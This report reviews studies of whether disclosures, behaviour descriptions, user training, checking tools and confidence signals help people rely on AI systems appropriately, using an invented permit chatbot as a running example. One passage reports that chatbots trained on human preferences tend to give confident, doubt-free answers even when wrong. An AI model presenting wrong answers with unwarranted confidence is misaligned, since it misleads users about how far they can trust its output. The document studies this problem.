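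A label can matter more when people might otherwise believe they are talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 participants exchange personal questions and answers online with partners whose replies came from a human or an AI system. In the more intimate exchanges, the AI created stronger feelings of closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human. This supports telling people at the start that they are talking to an AI. It is much weaker support for repeating this every few hours to someone who already knows. The study also tested brief encounters with strangers, not months of conversation with the same companion.

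### Can "not human" reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that repeatedly reminding people who seek out a companion chatbot that it isn't human may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee describes their February 2026 opinion paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite several studies in which users formed strong attachments even though they knew the chatbot was a machine. The case for reminders assumes that people become attached because they forget this.

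Researchers describe two ways a reminder that a chatbot is not human could backfire. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this could encourage them to disclose more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Other users feel supported by the chatbot and sad that it is not a person, so a reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

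An opinion piece in Undark (2025) takes the opposite view, calling for frequent reminders during conversations instead of a single disclosure. The reminders would tell users that the companion is a machine and that it has clear limits. If a user showed signs of danger, such as talking about self-harm, the chatbot would change how it responded and direct them to human support.

Neither side bases its argument on a trial of the reminders themselves. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer the possible harms from research on attachment and self-disclosure. They do not oppose all reminders. They expect less risk in conversations that are not emotionally intense, and they want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. Their argument is therefore strongest against current laws that require reminders at fixed intervals.

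Users also differ in how much protection they need. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people with cognitive impairment and caregivers about how 45 patients used AI. Protective measures, including ones that regulated the person's relationship with the AI system, supported patients with severe impairment but could restrict the autonomy of those with mild impairment. The study did not test reminders, but it gives reason to doubt that the same wording and schedule will suit everyone.

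### Reminders to take a break

The closest evidence on whether people like break reminders is slight and does not involve chatbots. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), 16 participants compared four ways of taking a break, including a plain reminder with a countdown. Nine ranked the reminder last for long-term use. Some found it monotonous and easy to ignore, and the countdown made some anxious about time. These are only preferences, and people may follow a reminder they dislike.

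Companies that run companion chatbots could get much better evidence from their own records. They could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders, then compare how many users ended the conversation within ten minutes and how soon they came back. They would also have to ask users how they felt, because a reminder could get someone to log off and still leave them lonelier than before.

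## Do specific descriptions, training and checking tools work better?

Instead of relying on a general warning, providers and deployers can describe the cases a system gets wrong, train people to work with it, or give them a tool for checking its answers. Some of these measures have improved people's decisions in experiments. But people who learned that an answer was probably wrong often had no better answer to replace it with.

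### Describing the cases a system gets wrong

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested behaviour descriptions on 225 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person did one of three tasks: deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine, labelling satellite images, or identifying birds. For each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI system's answers, and a third saw the same answers with behaviour descriptions.

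The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and told participants it was 90% accurate. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right 95% of the time on 20 ordinary items but did badly on the other ten, which came from two specific kinds of case.

| Task | Right on 40% of these | Right on 20% of these |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
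| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Beside each of these ten items, the third group saw a short statement of how often the AI was wrong on that kind of case. Unlike readers of a manual, they didn't have to remember a description or work out when it applied.

People given the descriptions did better than unaided people on two of the three tasks, hotel reviews and birds. On satellite images, unaided people were already right about 90% of the time, while the AI was right on only 73% of the 30 items, so it could do little to help them. The descriptions did not produce a significant overall gain over the AI alone on any task, though groups of about 25 people were too small to reveal a modest gain.

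In both successes, people with descriptions scored higher than unaided people, but they outscored the AI only on birds. On reviews, they were correct about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for unaided people, and would have done slightly better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI's errors on woodpeckers, but on none of the other five groups of weak cases. People who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did worse on woodpeckers than people who had no AI. The descriptions removed this loss, so they helped by stopping the AI from misleading people who could already tell the birds apart.

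According to Cabrera and colleagues, much of the overall gain came from the 20 ordinary items, where people with descriptions followed the AI more. They suggest that people find a system more dependable once they know its errors fall into a few groups. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone beat unaided people by roughly 14 percentage points, and people who also had descriptions beat unaided people by roughly 21. But the researchers report no significant difference on ordinary items between the two groups that had the AI, so the evidence is weaker than their discussion implies. If the effect is real, a description that leaves out a kind of error could also make people less likely to catch that error.

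The descriptions hardly changed how helpful or trustworthy participants found the AI, or how willing they were to use it again, and none of these differences was significant. A provider that only surveyed its users would have concluded that the descriptions had no effect.

The descriptions also took time to help people with the reviews. People who had them started at about the same accuracy as people with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, or 18 points over the whole task. A user who consults a system once a month may never get that much practice.

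### Why knowing that an answer is wrong is not enough

Participants could tell the two woodpeckers apart by sight but had much more trouble telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people judging reviews knew the AI was likely to be wrong but didn't know whether to override it. The benefit of overriding also depends on how much more accurate the user is than the system. If the system is right on 40% of short reviews and the user would be right on 50%, overriding it gives only one more correct answer for every ten reviews.

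The participants could have done better by accepting the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversing them on the two weak groups. Each review had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. This strategy would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right (19 + 3 + 4), while people with descriptions averaged about 21. They had the figures they needed, but a percentage would have been their only reason to believe the opposite answer.

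A provider that knew its system was wrong on 80% of such cases could reverse those answers in the software, but few errors are so easy to fix. Cabrera and colleagues note that repairing one fault in a model can introduce others, and that the necessary training data may be expensive. A behaviour description is therefore most useful when the user has or can get information the system lacks, as when a doctor can examine the patient.

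Many users of PermitGuide, the invented chatbot for shopkeepers, would not know the permit rules themselves. Telling a food truck owner that 71 in 100 answers are right would give them a reason to worry but wouldn't help them find a missing permit. A more useful description would also identify the usual mistake: "Answers about food trucks often leave out the fire permit. Ask the fire department whether you need one."

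### Telling people about false alarms

Some descriptions state what kind of error a system tends to make without identifying the cases. To study this, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people from a Canadian university search sonar images of the seabed for mines. A detection aid drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. It had two settings, one that gave more false alarms and one that missed more mines. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and how often to expect a false alarm.

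Both settings were right on 83% of images, but participants needed to be careful in different ways. The table below shows how far they could trust an alarm, or the absence of one, in each setting.

| In 100 images, 50 of them with a mine | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Images without an alarm that had no mine | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

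Participants had more reason to search the images the aid left unmarked when it gave fewer false alarms, and more reason to doubt its boxes when it gave more.

People who didn't know the setting became more likely to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, although mines were just as common as before. People who knew the setting responded much the same way in both settings. They also trusted the aid more, but were not significantly better at detecting mines.

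The aid did not help either group. After some practice, participants working without it were right on 84% of images, compared with 81% and 82% when they used it. With the setting that gave more false alarms, they were significantly worse at distinguishing images with and without mines than when they worked alone. Knocton and colleagues recommend disclosing the false-alarm rate partly because it raises trust, but higher trust in an aid that doesn't help is hard to count as an improvement.

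The wording of the disclosure may have limited its value. Participants heard that the aid would give false alarms on 24% or 12% "of the trials". These were its rates on images without a mine, so the rates across all images were half as high. The figure also wasn't the probability that a box contained a mine, which is what a person looking at the box would want to know. The researchers suggest testing that probability in future work. If only one image in 100 had a mine, about 4% of alarms at the setting with more false alarms would be correct, instead of 79%.

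### Teaching people when to defer

People may remember a system's weaknesses better if they discover them through practice. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave online workers a short course before they answered questions about text passages with an AI's help. Workers answered each practice question and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw what similar questions had in common and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI.

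An algorithm selected the practice questions using a simple theory of learning. The theory assumed that people who meet a new case recall similar ones and do what worked before, or follow their existing habits if nothing similar comes to mind. The algorithm picked the example that would prevent the most errors under this theory, then repeated this until it had a full set.

About half of the workers who took the course correctly identified where the AI went wrong, and they performed better. They may also have been more careful or more able to begin with, so the course may not explain all of their advantage.

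Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people the pattern instead of leaving them to find it. Their software searched for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing how they used the AI. A language model then described each group in words, such as clear, uncongested highways at night. The software ranked possible rules by how many errors they would prevent:

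gain from a rule = errors people make on those cases now − errors they would make by following the rule

By this measure, an accurate rule has no value if people already follow it. To calculate the gain, a provider must know how people behave with and without the system. For one task, the researchers first collected these data from 25 participants.

In that task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Before starting, they read on a card that the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%. In each lesson, they judged a photograph, learned the right answer, and read the rule for similar photographs. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong. This training improved accuracy by 5.2% compared with using the AI without training.

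The card is an example of a behaviour description that is hard to use. According to the card, the AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. Someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies without already knowing the answer. At most, they could infer that the AI was more likely to miss a light than to report one that wasn't there. A rule about highways at night is easier to apply, because a person can usually see whether it fits the photograph.

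The training had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. People who received only on-screen recommendations about when to use its answers did worse. The researchers had chosen subjects in which GPT-3.5 did much better or much worse than average, so there was a pattern to teach. The training may have failed to help because learning that the model is weak in a subject is of little use to people who don't know the subject either, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

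### Training people to use AI

Much training teaches people to get more out of AI rather than to recognise where it fails. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) describes a 2023 experiment which suggests that this can backfire. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on business problems, and about half of them were given a case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. These consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company staff held details that changed the answer.

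Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents giving an overview of how to use it well.

| | Correct recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60% | 26 minutes |

Consultants who received the overview did about 11 percentage points worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The data are roughly compatible with anything from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 1. Both groups with GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it.

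The overview group also finished significantly faster than the group with the tool alone. They may have become more willing to accept what GPT-4 produced, or just quicker at using it. On a different set of tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, the overview slightly improved the quality of people's work, even though it probably did harm on tasks where GPT-4 was weak.

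GPT-4 also made the wrong recommendations harder to spot for anyone judging them by how well they were argued. Graders who did not know the right answer scored recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and reasoning. Among consultants who reached the wrong conclusion, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher out of ten than those without it.

The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might solve the case easily. The experiment also included only one problem of this kind, so it can't show how often such training does harm. But an employer that teaches staff to write better prompts without telling them where the tool fails could still do the same harm.

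Training that covers AI's errors does not fully protect people from them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the patients.

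Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given advice without the errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the errors affected only the other three, the difference in correct diagnoses for those patients would be about 29 percentage points, twice the overall difference.

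Physicians did not have to use ChatGPT's advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT. They could also check a diagnosis against their usual reference sources.

The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it did not test whether the course worked. Untrained physicians might have followed even more of the bad advice. But following bad advice was still a large problem after 20 hours of instruction that included critical evaluation, so a hospital could not rely on a similar course as its only protection.

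### Short lessons for the public

Few people will take a 20-hour course before asking a chatbot a health question. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested lessons that take a few minutes. The analysis included 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. One group watched an animation lasting three minutes and 40 seconds, another looked through seven images with the same content, and a control group saw a graphic about healthy eating.

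The lessons distinguished general questions, such as what gout is, from riskier ones that call for personal medical advice, such as whether a relative should take a certain drug for it. Participants then read several scenarios and rated whether they would ask ChatGPT, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try").

| Average intention to ask ChatGPT | Animation | Images | Healthy eating |
|---|---|---|---|
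| Lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |

The lessons made people more reluctant to ask the riskier questions and did not affect their willingness to ask the others. This is better than a general loss of confidence, which would also have discouraged people from asking questions ChatGPT answers well. People who saw the lessons also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less.

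But the researchers measured intentions immediately after the lesson and never observed anyone asking a question. Ayre and colleagues point out that a change in intention may not change behaviour. Some participants may have repeated what they had just learned. About two-fifths had not asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months, so the scenarios were even more hypothetical for them.

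Even if people did avoid the riskier questions, they would not necessarily make better decisions. One scenario involved asking ChatGPT whether symptoms called for a visit to the doctor. Someone who skips the chatbot is probably safer if they call a nurse, but may not be if they do nothing. A trial of such lessons would have to record what people did instead of using the chatbot. The lessons also reflect what ChatGPT could do in late 2023 and early 2024, and a provider would need to revise them as its limits changed.

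### Giving people a way to check

With a checking tool, users don't need to know the right answer or remember a lesson. Liao and Sundar tested one in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot a question from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

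McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the four designs. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to press such a button before continuing.

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust in the system fell only among people who pressed a button to check, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked.

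That share is encouraging, but more than half accepted or rejected a health claim without checking it. The people who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, which could explain some of their lower trust. Everyone in the compulsory-button group had to check, so comparing that whole group with people who had no button is the fairest test of whether checking itself changes minds.

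The compulsory button could become less effective in everyday use, because people might have to press it dozens of times a week and get used to it. A provider could require it only for answers that might cause serious harm if wrong.

Because every answer in the experiment was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment could not show how people would respond when the tool confirmed a correct answer or failed to find evidence for one. A real tool would do both, and would sometimes be wrong itself. The researchers also measured how credible people found the information, but not whether it would lead anyone to choose ginger over chemotherapy.

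Other tools check the AI's advice before the user asks. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), with 72 physicians who had been trained in AI. The physicians assessed six patients with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and the advice on three of the patients again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a rating of the advice for each patient. The rating was shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, and was based on the average of scores from three other language models.

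Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All of the physicians had received AI training, so the information helped beyond what training alone had achieved. The trial combined the traffic light and the test score, so it cannot separate their effects. The traffic light is more likely to be the cause, because it varied from patient to patient, while the test score was the same for every piece of advice.

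### Which experiments measured behaviour

The best evidence about reliance comes from experiments that recorded what people did with an AI system's output. The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | Help that people received | Main comparison | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera and colleagues | Accuracy on weak cases, shown beside each one | AI alone, and no AI | Classifications |
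| Knocton and colleagues | The aid's false-alarm rate | The same aid without the figure | Mines reported |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | Practice examples | Workers who did not find the pattern | Answers to questions |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | Practice examples and written rules | AI without training | Traffic lights reported and answers to questions |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Overview of how to use GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone, and no AI | Business recommendations |
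| Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians | 20-hour course, given to everyone | Flawed and sound advice | Diagnoses |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | Healthy-eating graphic | None, only intentions |
| Liao and Sundar | Button for checking | Warning icon, and no help | Use of the optional button |
| Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | Test score and traffic lights | ChatGPT alone | Diagnoses |

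Most of this behaviour took place in exercises where a mistake harmed nobody. The consultants had more at stake than most, because the lowest-scoring 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. Researchers also made sure that people received the help. Participants in the Australian trial could not leave the page until the animation had finished, whereas a user at home could close it early.

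Of these experiments, only Liao and Sundar's compared specific help with a general warning, and the specific help worked better for people who used it. The others show whether help was better than no help, or whether trained people still made mistakes. Comparing them with experiments on disclaimers is unreliable because the people, tasks and error rates all differed.

PermitGuide's provider could compare the general warning with the detailed statement directly by randomly showing each shopkeeper one or the other, then checking whether they applied for the right permits. This test would need many more people than most of these experiments had. If 70% of shopkeepers with the general warning applied for the right permits, reliably detecting a rise to 75% would take about 1,250 people in each group. Few laboratories can recruit that many business owners, but a large city's permit office may hear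 from that many within a few months.

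## Can the system itself tell users when to stop relying on it?

A boundary statement describes kinds of cases in advance. PermitGuide could also signal doubt about a particular answer when it shows that answer. Software can do this in five main ways, and each needs different information.

| Signal | What PermitGuide might do | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Reply that it has no reliable answer about awnings | An estimate of whether it can answer, and a threshold below which it stops |
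| Doubt in words | Begin the answer with "I'm not sure, but" | An estimate of whether this answer is right, and wording that readers interpret as intended |
| Confidence figure | Show "70% likely to be right" | An estimate that matches how often such answers are right |
| Referral to a person | Reply to a question about tips with the labour office's number | A way to recognise the topic, or danger to the user |
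| Prompt about over-reliance | Interrupt an owner who keeps accepting answers about food trucks without opening the rules | A record of what the user does, and an estimate of whether they would do better another way |

Referring users elsewhere requires the least of the system, which only has to recognise the topic. PermitGuide, for example, could send every question about tips to the labour office, including those it would have answered correctly. Declining to answer, expressing doubt and giving a confidence figure all require the system to estimate how likely a given answer is to be right. Prompting users about over-reliance requires the most, because the system has to compare its own reliability with the user's.

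Developers have several ways to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so on a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For short written answers, they gave each answer back to the model, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". A developer can also ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate.

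None of these methods checks the answer against a source. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that the probability of a model producing a sentence may not be what users mean by uncertainty. Users want to know whether the sentence is correct.

### How often models decline

Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline questions they cannot answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions. The current version has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

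The company calls its measure the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise answered partially or declined. It is not the share of all the model's answers that were wrong, because the formula leaves out correct answers.

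Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives that figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%.

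The models ran at different effort settings, which control how much computation they do before answering. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" and the Google models at "high", which was the top setting for Argon according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). At medium effort, Carbon's rate was 4% instead of 11%, so a user who turns up the effort to get better answers may also get more guesses.

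A low rate doesn't make a model useful. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures one can estimate how many of 100 questions a model would get right, get wrong or decline.

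| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to 12 of the 21 questions it fails, but it has the best net score because it fails so few. Argon gives almost no wrong answers but leaves half of the questions without a full answer.

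The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable is well ahead. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, accepting a wrong recommendation lost players four times what accepting a right one earned. With those payoffs, Carbon and Argon would each score about 40 points, Fable 31 and Opus about −4. The calculation assumes that users act on every answer and lose nothing when a model declines. A shopkeeper who has to spend an hour on the phone after each refusal might still prefer Fable.

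### What a confidence figure has to get right

If a system can only answer or decline, users can't tell its strong answers from its weak ones. A confidence figure can separate them, but only if it is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

Suppose PermitGuide answers 100 questions. It gets 57 of 60 simple questions and 24 of 40 complicated ones right, which leaves 19 errors. An owner can check answers with the permit office, and a check always finds an error if there is one. The table compares three ways of labelling the same 100 answers.

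| Figures shown for simple and complicated questions | Errors found by checking the 40 answers with the lowest figures | Errors found by checking every answer below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 16 | 16 |
| 81% for all | about 8 | 0 |
| 99% and 90% | 16 | 0 |

The labels of 95% and 60% are calibrated for each kind of question (57 ÷ 60 = 0.95 and 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60), so both ways of checking work. Labelling every answer 81% is also calibrated overall, since 81 of the 100 answers are right. But the owner then has to pick 40 answers to check at random and finds only about eight errors (40 × 0.19 ≈ 8).

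PermitGuide's confidence labels of 99% and 90% are too high, especially on complicated questions, where it is right only 60% of the time. But answers labeled 99% are still more reliable than those labeled 90%. An owner who uses this difference to decide which answers to check finds 16 of the 19 errors, while one who trusts the 90% label checks nothing and misses all 19.

A confidence figure therefore needs discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, to help the owner decide which answers to check first. It also needs calibration to help them decide how many are worth checking.

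*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A version of PermitGuide with this pattern might show 90% confidence for simple questions and 80% for complicated ones, which would hide most of the difference in its accuracy. Models in the study that reasoned before answering gave more nuanced estimates.

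Even accurate figures help only if readers can use them, and people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical probabilities and charts of uncertainty, according to research that Kim and colleagues review. But the review also describes an experiment in which showing a system's numerical confidence helped people classify sentiment and answer questions better. In another, dot plots of a system's uncertainty about house prices made people slow down and think analytically. Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting the words a model was least sure of, but this did not clearly improve reliance.

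### What readers infer from an answer

When a chatbot doesn't state its confidence as a number, readers have to judge it from the prose. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

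The researchers looked for two differences between the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates. A "calibration gap" means the readers' estimates match the model's actual accuracy less well than its internal confidence does. A "discrimination gap" means the readers' estimates are worse than that confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, a model gives its wrong answer an internal probability of 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation gives that answer a probability of 0.95.

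Participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who had seen chatbots do better elsewhere would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised participants' confidence.

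In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with less certain language for answers the model was less confident in. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from their ordinary explanations. A provider with access to those probabilities could use them to choose the wording.

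The main results concern what people believed about the answers. They don't show how many people would have looked for another source after reading a doubtful explanation.

### Doubt in words

Kim and colleagues measured whether people answer differently when an AI expresses doubt. They asked 404 participants difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw responses from a fictional search engine. Those responses could include first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…") in one group and impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") in another, while the third group saw no expressions of doubt.

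First-person doubt made participants less confident in the system's answers and less likely to agree with them. They also got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that they improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person wording is better, because effects of similar size can produce one significant result and one non-significant result.

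The researchers used both right and wrong responses and chose at random which ones expressed doubt. The doubt helped even though it was not designed to identify the wrong answers. It may have made people think again or check the linked sources. Doubt that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more, because people who rejected the doubtful answers would reject fewer right ones.

Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

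| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages all come in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase. With so few responses, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is probably real. A developer whose model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question could easily choose a phrase that makes nearly everyone follow the model's answer.

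People also relied heavily on answers that had no marker of certainty. Leaving out the marker is therefore risky, because readers may take a plain statement as a confident one. The models' unprompted answers seldom included expressions of doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably have a lower error rate on the same questions.

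Training may be one reason for the reluctance. Developers often train chatbots on records of which of two responses people preferred, and *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the people making such choices were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This training could therefore remove some expressions of uncertainty that would have helped users. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models tend to produce confident, fluent text by default, and that users may mistake confidence and fluency for reliability.

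Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends that designers have systems express doubt in the first person to reduce over-reliance, sometimes with a number, such as "I am 60% confident that…". Kim and colleagues describe how such wording could backfire by making a system seem more transparent or more human, which might lead people to trust it more than it deserves.

### Referring people to a doctor

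A chatbot can tell someone to see a doctor without estimating whether its own answer is right. But companies have been dropping medical disclaimers, O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the research behind the article, told O'Donnell that removing them may be a way to win trust and increase use. Pataranutaporn's own research found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions.

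The suggestion about motives is only an outside opinion. A company might also remove a disclaimer because users had stopped reading it or because it cluttered answers to harmless questions. General warnings have achieved little in experiments, so removing a stock sentence from every medical answer may do little harm.

Referrals can be more selective than that. The short lessons that Ayre and colleagues tested taught people to separate general health questions from those that call for personal advice, and a chatbot could make the same distinction. It could explain what gout is without a referral, but refer someone to a pharmacist if they ask whether to stop taking a drug. This would protect people who have never had a lesson. However, the software would have to classify questions correctly, and someone who mentions an urgent symptom in a general question might get no referral.

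Pataranutaporn also objects to leaving the judgement to users, arguing that a company frees itself of the obligation to give correct advice when it hopes people will use its chatbot responsibly. The same objection applies if a company uses referrals to excuse bad answers. If its chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug and then recommends a pharmacist, the company is still responsible for the advice.

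### Prompts timed to over-reliance

Signals attached to an answer are the same for careful and careless users. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested prompts that depend on what the user does. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and examining the photograph themselves, which took longer.

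The drone's inspections were right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. The screen went dark and foggy, and an always-visible indicator showed the drop. Participants knew that people were right about 75% of the time on average, so they had good reason to take over.

The software classed a choice as over-trust if two conditions held:

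participant chooses automatic inspection, and P(person is right) > P(drone is right)

If this happened at a checkpoint and at least one of the previous two, participants got a cue just after choosing automatic inspection, except in a control group that got none. The cue was a written message ("This choice might not be a good idea."), a red warning triangle, a falling tone or a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, depending on the group.

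| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, bad weather | Correct inspections, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The bad-weather figures cover the six checkpoints at which cues could appear. Without a cue, people hardly changed their behavior, even when the screen showed a storm and an indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked because it mentioned the participants' choice, and so pointed to something they could do differently, while the other cues only attracted attention.

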